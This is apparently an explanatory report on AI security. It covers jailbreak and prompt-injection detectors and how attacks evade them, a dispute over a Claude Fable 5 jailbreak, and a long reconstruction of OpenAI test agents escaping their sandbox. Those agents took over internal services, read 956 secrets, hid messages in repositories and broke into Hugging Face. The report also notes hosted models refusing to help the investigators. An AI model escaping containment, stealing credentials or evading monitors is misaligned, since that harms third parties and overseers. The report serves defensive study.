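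Anthropic's probe did better, missing very few recorded attacks under an even stricter limit when its threshold was set on WildChat. Its task was probably easier, because it covered a narrow range of dangerous subjects, while the detectors in this study had to recognise many kinds of harmful requests. The comparison also shows the value of setting a threshold on real conversations. Kramár and colleagues took a related precaution with Google's probes by choosing thresholds on one set of prompts and measuring the errors on sets with a different mix, to reveal any threshold that suited only the first set.

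### How a good average can hide a missed attack

Even with a threshold set on real prompts, MTK almost never caught some kinds of attack. One family, SAA, adds a special string of text to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK's AUROC for this family was 0.918, so a random attack scored higher than a random harmless prompt about 92% of the time. Yet at the 5% threshold, MTK flagged only one of the 500 attacks.

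Both results can be true. For example, a detector's threshold might be set so that it flags the 50 highest-scoring of 1,000 harmless prompts. If every attack in a family scores higher than 918 of those prompts but lower than the other 82, the AUROC is 0.918. The detector still catches none of the attacks, because even 32 of the harmless prompts it doesn't flag score higher than they do.

A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. On Llama-2, MTK's scores for the SAA attacks were clustered just below the threshold. Allowing a false alarm rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% would have raised its detection rate for these attacks from 11.4% to 100%.

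Averaging detection rates over attack families causes a similar problem. MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on Llama-3 if all twelve families count equally, but attackers do not choose their methods at random. Someone who discovers that SAA works will keep using it, and MTK caught only 0.2% of those attacks. Similar failures occurred in 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, where at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%.

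Giving a detector examples of an attack it misses can help it catch that attack but make it miss more of the others. The researchers replaced 200 of MTK's malicious reference prompts with prompts resembling SAA attacks. On Llama-3, the detection rate for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, both rates fell, from 43.8% to 32.4% for SAA and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the other families.

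The text-based detector, which measures how improbable a prompt's wording is, did much better on this family. On three of the four models it caught every SAA attack even at the 1% limit. But it caught less than a fifth of attacks on average, since many jailbreaks use ordinary language. It would be more useful alongside an internal detector than in place of one.

These detection rates are for attack prompts, many of which don't produce anything dangerous. In a check of 40 answers that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three contained help that someone could act on. On the other hand, all the attacks came from published collections, and nobody had adapted them to evade the detectors.

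### Why detecting altered inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them

An attacker who knows how a detector works can look for inputs that it misses. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten methods for detecting pictures altered to fool an image classifier, and found ways to evade all ten. The methods relied on differences between altered and natural pictures that their designers had assumed were basic, but an altered picture can fool a classifier without them.

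Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that the two tasks are closer in difficulty than they had seemed. Detection had seemed easier because a detector only has to flag that something is wrong with a picture, while a classifier has to find the correct label despite the alteration.

In the theorem, a detector is a classifier that may reject a picture instead of labelling it. It is robust up to a distance ε if it labels the original picture correctly and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. Tramèr shows how to use such a detector to build an ordinary classifier that is correct for every altered version within ε/2:

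- Run the detector on the picture. If it gives a label, use that label.
- If it rejects the picture, search all pictures within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use the label of that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different picture first, but the label will still be correct. If x is the original, x̂ the altered version and x′ the picture that the search finds, then:

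d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is within ε of the original, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance. Anyone who claims to detect alterations up to a certain size is therefore also claiming to classify pictures correctly after alterations half that size.

Tramèr used this result to check 14 published detectors. Twelve of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against alterations that reduced the best real classifier to 30%. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

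The theorem requires a true measure of distance, in which a detour through a third picture is never shorter than the direct route. It also allows the search unlimited computing time, so the resulting classifier is not practical to build. A good detector might therefore exist where no good practical classifier does. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a lack of training data than of computation, and that this construction needs no more data than the detector did.

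The theorem does not apply directly to jailbreaks, because an attacker can rewrite a request completely and there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two prompts. For language models, the main evidence comes from experiments.

### Attacks adapted to each defence

In October 2025, a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team adapted its attacks to each defence instead of using a fixed set. Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

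Four of the defences were separate detectors that screened text for prompt injections. The attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. PIGuard may have done better partly because it raises alarms more readily, since it also flagged many harmless tool outputs in Liu's tests. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario.

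Many of the successful texts did not look obviously harmful. A detector strict enough to flag them would also flag many innocent messages. Providers have to keep false alarms low for honest users, so attacks that resemble those users' messages can get through.

The researchers were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take, so the percentages do not mean that 90% of real attacks get through. They assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and their automated attacks on the detectors also used the detector's score after each attempt, which a provider doesn't have to reveal.

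### Effort and exposure

The amount of work an attack takes matters to a provider, because a detector that a skilled attacker can eventually evade may still make the attack slower and easier to notice. Nasr and colleagues consider detectors useful for blocking some unsophisticated attacks, but limited. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic aimed to make broad jailbreaks very hard for more capable attackers to find, and to notice successful ones quickly through monitoring. It also began to keep customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

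Repeated alarms are easier to recognise than a single attack that works the first time. Suppose that 1% of an attacker's attempts succeed without raising an alarm, 50% raise an alarm and the rest fail unnoticed. On average, the attacker would raise 50 alarms before the first success. If the provider closed the account at the first alarm, the attacker would have only about a 2% chance of succeeding before that. However, the attacker could open more accounts, and a provider with 5,000 false alarms a day might not notice the 50 real ones.

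This advantage disappears if the attacker can practise elsewhere. Three of the four detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested are not proprietary, so someone could practise on a private copy and send the provider only the finished attack. This is much harder with a probe that reads the activations of a model only the provider can run. The effort of finding an attack also protects the system only until someone shares a working method, because later attackers don't have to repeat the search.

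### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how seriously to take a single bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had stronger safeguards for general use, while only a small group of partners received Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw.

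On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the bypass as narrow, essentially a request for the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, and the company argued that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It said that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to withdraw a model, companies could hardly release new ones.

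Administration officials rejected this argument and said the bypass unlocked dangerous hacking abilities, according to Fortune (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak before the government acted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, sided with Anthropic. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the findings and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask.

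The two sides applied different standards. For the officials, it was enough that someone had got past the safeguards and reached abilities they considered dangerous. Anthropic wanted to know whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get from other models.

By Anthropic's standard, the evidence favours the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration. However, these tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so they did not show what the technique could do with harder targets.

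Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, proposed an experiment to settle whether the bypass gives attackers a real advantage. Testers would take unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos could find and exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Some would look for the flaw with Fable and the reported technique, without knowing where it was, and others would use the weaker models. Better results from the Fable group would show that the bypass does give attackers that advantage.

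The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That rate applies only to this technique, and the classifier could still miss others. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the model was more restrictive after it returned.

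Anthropic had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A jailbreak that works only on requests within this margin gets answers the company would have been fairly comfortable giving anyway. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by then were of this kind. A provider with a wide margin will see more bypasses that do little harm, so counting bypasses would make a cautious provider look worse.

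The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. That goal does not tell other companies how many attacks a safeguard may miss, or which ones. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale for judging jailbreaks, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, and uses four criteria:

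- How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- How little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
- How easily an attacker could find out about the technique.

A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools stays at level 0, whatever its other scores would be. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability. A jailbreak that made a model find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would be rated 0 today because every vulnerability scanner detects the flaw.

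Amazon's finding would probably be at or near the bottom of this scale, as Anthropic argued during the dispute. A government might reasonably want someone other than the provider to do the scoring. A jailbreak's rating also depends on what other companies release. If a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a jailbreak that was dangerous the week before could drop to level 0, even though attackers can now do more harm.

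## How long does it take to notice an attack?

An alarm limits the damage from an attack only if someone acts on it before the attacker finishes. A classifier can stop a dangerous answer within moments, but some intruders have stayed hidden in company networks for more than a year.

### Five delays between an attack and its end

Security teams usually quote two figures. The time to detect runs from the attack's first action until a defender recognises the attack, and the time to contain runs from then until the attacker loses access. Five separate delays make up these two figures:

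- Scoring a request or event. A classifier that runs while the model is answering has milliseconds, or at most a few seconds, because a user is waiting.
- Raising an alarm. One openly dangerous request can trigger an alarm at once, but an attack spread over many requests becomes visible only after enough of them have arrived. The detector that compared each picture with the 50 nearest earlier ones needed about 50 queries before it could react.
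- Reading the alarm. This takes minutes if the system pages someone, or a whole weekend if the alarm waits in a queue until Monday.
- Understanding the attack. Investigators have to establish whether the alarm is real, what the attacker reached and which credentials are no longer safe. This can take hours or months.
- Removing access. Cancelling one key takes seconds, but an intruder who has created other keys stays inside until the defender finds them all.

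Faster software mainly shortens the first two delays. The others also depend on who is on duty, what they know and whether they have the authority to stop something.

The list also shows why "detected" is ambiguous. If a system raises an alarm on Saturday and the person on call dismisses it as harmless, the company has a record of the alarm but has not recognised the attack. This happened at OpenAI two weeks before its models broke into Hugging Face.

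### The Hugging Face break-in from both sides

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full abilities, it ran the tests without its usual safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to their tasks. An unreleased research model did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

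Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, which noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises. OpenAI's technical report followed on 26 August, together with a 91-page analysis by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Together, the two companies' accounts give this sequence, with times in UTC:

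| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reports a scan of the research network. Responders let the test continue. | |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal software service. They shut it down and rebuild it. | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. | |
| 9–10 July | Agents collect exposed credentials and prepare the attack on other companies' services. | Agents look for ways in. |
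| 11 July | | Agents read secrets from a server at 04:38 and run their own commands from 16:07. |
| 12 July | | Agents copy private data. |
| 13 July | | Agents copy source code. Hugging Face cuts off their network access, and the last recorded action is at 14:14. |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing whose model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. | |
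| 19 July | An alert arrives at 12:03. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37. | |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and get in touch. | Hugging Face replies that it has already replaced two of them. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible. | |

Accounts of how long the attack lasted differ because they count from different starting points. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, starting at 02:28 on 9 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives two and a half days, which fits the period from the first leak of secrets on 11 July. The shorter period is the fairer measure of how long Hugging Face took to detect the attack, because the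 agents spent much of the first two days on other companies' systems.

### How OpenAI judged its alerts

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over a service that supplied software packages to the test machines. An alert about a network scan came the next day. Responders correctly traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the service to leave notes for one another. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alert may have seemed harmless because a hacking test is supposed to produce hostile-looking activity.

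The agents carried on for another week, until they overloaded the service late on 4 July. The investigation that followed revealed the takeover. Detection took about a day if measured to the alert, but almost nine days if measured to when OpenAI recognised that agents controlled the service.

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the agents' message board or realise how much the agents' communication mattered. They treated the takeover as a flaw in one service and had it repaired. The company now concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

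The alert on 19 July was for unusual use of account permissions. By 14:43, agents had read 956 secrets from an internal store, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They took full control of an underlying server at 15:59 and created an administrator account at 16:48. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert, and deleted the administrator account at 00:55 the next morning.

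Removing the agents took even longer. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created, and disabled 311 repositories the models had used for messages. OpenAI stopped running the research model altogether on 25 July, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another version from the same family.

All three alerts came on a weekend, as did most of the attack on Hugging Face. That is a reason to test how well a team responds on a Sunday, though it doesn't prove that thin staffing caused the delays.

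OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered almost by accident that their investigations were connected. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that they had already been cancelled because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. The companies had been in contact three days earlier without making the connection, but OpenAI was then asking only whether its own data was safe.

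### A rule for alerts that nobody can explain

OpenAI has since set two time limits for a system that monitors its models' written reasoning and actions. The system should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and if the teams can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody answers.

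If the same limits had applied to the alert of 19 July and staff had met them, the tests would have stopped by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

More importantly, the new rule stops the test when staff are unsure, because the test can continue only if someone shows that the alert is false. In June it continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The drawback is that every false alarm staff can't quickly explain interrupts an experiment. A company can accept that more easily for its own research than for a service with paying customers.

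OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have paged its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company tuned its methods knowing about this incident. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it. An earlier alarm would have helped only if the person reading it had decided differently.

### How Hugging Face found and reconstructed the attack

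In its first statement, Hugging Face credited the AI system that sorts its security signals. Its later account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), was more critical of the company's defences. According to noze, several security tools raised signals during the attack, but the company did not give them enough priority or connect them in time. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that each of the agents' early probes looked too minor to pass on to a person.

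The two accounts are compatible. The AI system did find the attack by combining the signals, but not quickly. The agents had been reading Hugging Face's secrets for more than two days by the time the company cut off their access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week.

Working out what had happened was a separate task from noticing the attack. The log held 17,600 events, which would take one analyst about 290 hours to review at one minute per event. It also contained a lot of misleading material, including long passages of AI agents talking to themselves and test code that looked like malware. Hugging Face's own AI agents went through the log in hours.

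The agents had compressed and scrambled the data they took, so some of the evidence in the logs was unreadable. A simple search found only a quarter of the stolen credentials, and the investigators recovered the rest after reproducing the agents' encoding. Hugging Face also replaced credentials as a precaution, which reduced the risk of leaving stolen ones in use because the search had missed them.

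Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the hosted models that refused to help with this work were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Refusals like this delay investigators when speed matters most, so Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model they can run on their own machines before they need it. Running the model in-house also kept the attack data and stolen credentials inside the company.

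### How fast attackers move

Human criminals who use AI can move faster than either side responded in this incident. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who went from one stolen developer token to full administrative control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another case, an attacker took data in bulk from an enterprise software company within hours of first gaining access. A third operation, in which AI agents did nearly all of the work, collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

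OpenAI's responders took five and a half hours after their alert to begin stopping the tests. At that speed, a response to the three-hour attack would have begun more than two hours after the attacker had control, even if the alert had come at the first step. However, Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so three hours is not typical for an intrusion.

Older criminal methods have also become faster. Many gangs specialise, so one group breaks in and another steals data or locks the victim's files. *M-Trends 2026*, the annual report of Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026).

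The figure is so low because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so no separate hand-over is needed. It doesn't measure how long the second group takes to finish its work. But defenders have largely lost the several hours in which a minor malware alert used to be the only sign of trouble. Kutscher therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as warnings of a larger attack.

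This advice is hard to follow when most minor alerts are false. One option is to automate responses that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse, such as suspending one login session, and leave the rest to a person. Decoy credentials also help, and SANS recommends using them liberally against AI agents, which have trouble telling them from valid ones.

Some attackers also try to delay detection. The operators of the espionage campaign against Ukrainian and other European bodies used malware that stopped victims' computers from receiving security updates, which contained descriptions of new malware that might have exposed the intrusion.

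### What the industry's figures count

The best-known general figure is Mandiant's median dwell time, the median number of days an attacker is inside a victim's systems before anyone notices. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, it was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as IT workers under false identities. Detection is still much faster than in 2015, when the median was 146 days, according to Fixed Intel.

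These numbers come from Mandiant's own investigations, so they cover organisations that called in a specialist firm. They leave out small incidents that a company handled alone. Like any median detection time, they also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet.

For the same reason, the median can rise even if defenders are not getting slower. Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase to intruders who stay undetected for longer, often in network-edge equipment that keeps few security records. If investigators get better at finding these old intrusions, the median rises in the year they find them.

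A short dwell time isn't always a success, because some attackers announce the break-in themselves with a ransom note. The note ends the dwell time just as an alarm would, but by then the attacker has usually done the damage. Victims discovered 52% of the intrusions themselves, up from 43% in 2024, and learned of another 34% from an outside organisation. The remaining 14% probably include cases in which the victim learned of the intrusion from a ransom note.

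Long dwell times also make an attack harder to understand afterwards. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days. If one of them discovers a typical espionage intrusion on day 122, it has already lost the records of the first 32 days, including those that show how the intruder got in. Kutscher cites intrusions with the BRICKSTORM malware that lasted nearly 400 days.

All of these figures describe intrusions into company networks, so they are a rough guide to break-ins at an AI company. They don't cover jailbreaks, prompt injections or distillation campaigns, for which no comparable median exists. Individual cases suggest that detection often takes weeks when the attacker uses a model through its normal interface. One ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen AI key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a letter to two senators on 10 June, Anthropic described Alibaba traffic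 that had begun on 22 April, so Anthropic took at most seven weeks to recognise that campaign, and longer to end it.

Defenders sometimes discover an episode only while investigating a later one. After July, OpenAI used new methods to search the records of millions of earlier model runs. It found that, during the training that produced the research model, agents had increasingly probed the systems around them and shared information they were not supposed to share. The records had existed for weeks, but nobody had searched them for this behaviour.

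### Which harms an earlier alarm prevents

The usual argument for fast detection is that an attacker with less time does less damage. How far this is true depends on the shape of the harm. As a simplification, the harm after t hours is:

harm = F + r × min(t, T)

Here F is the harm done when the attack first succeeds, r is the further harm per hour, and T is the time the attacker needs to finish. Faster detection can't reduce F, and it reduces the further harm only if the detection time t falls below T.

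A company can halve its average time to detect an attack and still lose just as much data to fast attackers. Suppose an intruder copies one terabyte at one gigabit per second, which takes about 2.2 hours. Cutting the time to detect from 14 days to seven saves none of the data, because the copy is already complete. Cutting it to one hour saves 55% of the data.

Some attacks do almost all their harm at once. If a model has given someone workable instructions for a weapon, or an email assistant has sent private messages to a stranger, detecting the attack five minutes later can't undo the disclosure. It can still help the operator prevent a second attempt and warn the people affected.

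Other harms grow steadily. The fake dating apps sent about 170,000 messages a day, so every day of delay exposed more people to the fraud. Developers downloaded an average of 500 copies of the tampered Cline software an hour. In a distillation campaign of 2 million exchanges a day, stopping the traffic one day earlier denies the attacker 2 million answers, unless the attacker has other accounts ready.

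The break-in at Hugging Face combined both kinds of harm. The table counts the hours from the first leak of secrets on 11 July:

| Hours after the first leak | What the agents had gained |
|---|---|
| 0 | Secrets from one server |
| 0.4 | Working credentials, shared with other agents |
| 11.5 | The ability to run commands on a server |
| 18 | Administrator rights over several clusters |
| 44 | Private source code |
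| 58 | Last recorded action |

No human team would have prevented the first leak, and few would have reacted within the 26 minutes before the credentials spread. But most of the harm from a stolen credential comes when someone uses it. Hugging Face had about eleven hours to cancel the credentials and fix the flaw, which could have kept the agents from running commands on its servers. A response within a working day would have prevented most of what followed, while waiting a week would have been too late to prevent any of it.

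The agents did less damage than their access allowed. They copied test solutions, credentials and source code, but Hugging Face found no changes to its public models or datasets. According to Forlini, whenever the agents called a cloud function that could destroy something, they only simulated the action. An attacker who wanted to delete data or demand a ransom would have had administrator rights for about 40 hours.

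Responders who move quickly can also miss the cause of an attack. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI took the compromised service offline, closed the known flaw and had a rebuilt version running within hours. But the agents still had the same impossible tasks and still tended to work together, and they were back on the internet within two days.

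## Is detection cheaper than prevention?

Detection usually costs less to run because a detector doesn't interfere with most users or most of the model's work. It saves money only if it catches an attack before most of the harm is done. Prevention works even when nobody notices the attack, but many preventive measures make the system less useful to everyone, even though most users never encounter an attacker.

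### What detection costs

A company that relies on detection pays for compute, reviewers and data storage. It also wrongly refuses some users, and some attackers do harm before anyone notices.

Compute is often the smallest of these costs. Anthropic estimates that its probe-based system would add about 1% to compute use. *AttriGuard* (2026) compared defences for AI agents and found that agents with small classifier filters ran about as fast as agents without them, and sometimes faster, because the filters removed text the agents would otherwise have processed. More thorough checks take more time and compute. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that replays parts of an agent's work to find out what influenced its actions. With this defence, harmless tasks took 2.2 times as long and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

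Reviewers can easily cost more than the computers. The detector in the earlier example raised about 5,000 false alarms a day. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need about 52 people working eight-hour shifts every day of the year.

A detector also needs constant upkeep. Swanda and colleagues explain that Cisco keeps a large store of prompts, including customers' prompts where it has permission, and uses several language models and human reviewers to label them. The labels on harmless prompts have to be extremely accurate, because if reviewers mislabel one prompt in 100, the company cannot tell whether its detector flags one harmless prompt in 1,000. Cisco also runs each new detection model alongside the old one before moving customers to it, which takes days to weeks.

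Refused users and undiscovered harm rarely appear in a security budget, so detection can look cheaper than it is.

### What robust training costs

Prevention also has hidden costs. Identity checks turn away some honest customers, patching takes engineers' time, and companies earn nothing from features they withhold, such as Claude Fable 5's biology answers at launch. Companies seldom publish these costs, but researchers have measured two other kinds of prevention in detail: training models to resist attacks and restricting what agents can do.

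In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. For image classifiers, the usual method makes ten small changes, one after another, to each training picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step then takes about nine times as much computation. Their best model labelled only 74% of attacked pictures correctly on CIFAR-10, a simple test with ten categories. They estimated that matching human performance, about 90%, would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

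Raff, Benaroch and Farris give a much higher figure in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, 100 to over 1,000 times the compute of normal training. The figures may differ because nine times is the compute for one training step, while a robust model usually also needs to be larger and to train on more data. Newer methods that attack each picture in a single step add little compute, but they have not solved the problem. A model trained with one of them, *SORA* (2026), recognised 57% of ordinary pictures and 19% of attacked ones in a test with 100 categories.

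Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the adversarially trained models were less accurate by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test, and by 8.5 points on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories.

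Prevention may be less demanding for language models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses experiments in which researchers trained language models to recognise spam despite attacks. The target was to cut the attack success rate to 10% or less while losing no more than two percentage points of accuracy on unattacked messages. Larger models needed less compute to reach this target, relative to the compute used in their original training. But no model reached it when the attack used in training was weaker than the one used in the test.

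Training a model to resist prompt injection can also change how it treats harmless material. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tested one such method, SecAlign, on the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. After training, the model obeyed planted instructions in 0.7% of cases, down from 49.1%, and processed the text faithfully in 67.0%, up from 50.2%. However, it also ignored the text in 26.1% of cases, up from 7.7%. This is a problem when, for example, a user asks for a summary of an email and the assistant skips part of it because it resembles an attack.

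### When robustness is worth its price

Raff and colleagues, writing in 2025, worked out how much accuracy a company should be willing to give up. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that the robust model does as well on attacks as on other inputs, and that every mistake costs the same. Leaving out the cost of training, the two models are then equally good when:

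z = A × p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, z is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using.

Bunzel's measurements suggest that few image classifiers would pass this test. Suppose a company receives 100,000 pictures, of which 1,000 are attacks. Robust ImageNet models lost an average of 8.5 points of accuracy, so one would make about 8,400 extra mistakes on the harmless pictures. These models averaged 46.7% accuracy under attack, so it would correctly label about 467 of the attacked pictures. The robust model would be worth using only if a mistake caused by an attacker did about 18 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

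Prevention is sometimes worth the expense. A bank that wrongly approves a loan may recover some of the money from an honest borrower, but not from a criminal who has already moved it abroad. Raff and colleagues recommend robust models mainly for governments, banks and companies whose models other firms build into their own products. They also see a need for them where attackers can study a copy of the model, as they can with antivirus software sold to the public.

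Raff and colleagues recommend cheaper measures for most other companies, such as asking for a credit card at sign-up, signing training data cryptographically so that tampering can be detected, and checking a random sample of the model's decisions by hand. In one of their examples, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to deceive a Chinese government system that checked invoices by face recognition, and obtained $77 million. Raff and colleagues think registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key would have been a better remedy than a more robust face recogniser.

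Although they thought it unrealistic that someone would steal a model through its interface, because building one would be easier, the distillation campaigns of 2026 show that some companies find copying worth the effort. The formula still works, but a company has to keep updating its estimate of p.

### What it costs to separate instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is the best-known agent design for preventing prompt injection. It uses two language models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The other reads emails, web pages and other outside material, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can apply security rules before each tool call. An instruction planted in outside material cannot add a step, because the model that writes the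 program never reads that material.

The planning model also never reads any useful information in that material. If a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in a document, the model has to write the program without having read them.

Stronger models lose less performance under this restriction. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent gives work to several others. The share of professional tasks completed fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate security test, CaMeL cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks worked because one agent copied outside text into its instructions to another. An improved version that sends such text through a separate channel stopped all of them,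 but lowered task completion by another 3.2 points on average.

GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack in that security test without CaMeL, so adding the design prevented no attacks and reduced the number of tasks the model completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might still have succeeded. As models improve, such a design may interfere less with their tasks, but it may also prevent fewer attacks.

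Weak models pay much more. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, tested several designs on 15 open-weight models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer:

| Design | Tokens per task | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 28,000 | 59.4% | 16.7% |
| DRIFT | 28,100 | 35.7% | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 93,700 | 24.9% | 0.14% |
| CapLite | 17,100 | 28.1% | 0% |

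CaMeL used so many tokens partly because small models often wrote programs that didn't run and had to try again. One model never produced a working program for 68% of tasks. CapLite avoids this by having the model fill in a simple plan, which fixed rules then check. For example, the agent can send money only to a recipient the user named. CapLite used fewer tokens than the undefended agent, but its main drawback was that it completed less than half as many harmless tasks.

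The extra tokens and delay depend heavily on the setting. With GPT-4o, CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent on a typical task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). *ToolFence* (2026) measured an average of 81.7 seconds per task with CaMeL, 6.3 seconds without it, and 10.3 seconds with ToolFence, a newer design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) reports that reusing earlier results and replacing some model calls with ordinary software can cut CaMeL's tokens and delay by up to half.

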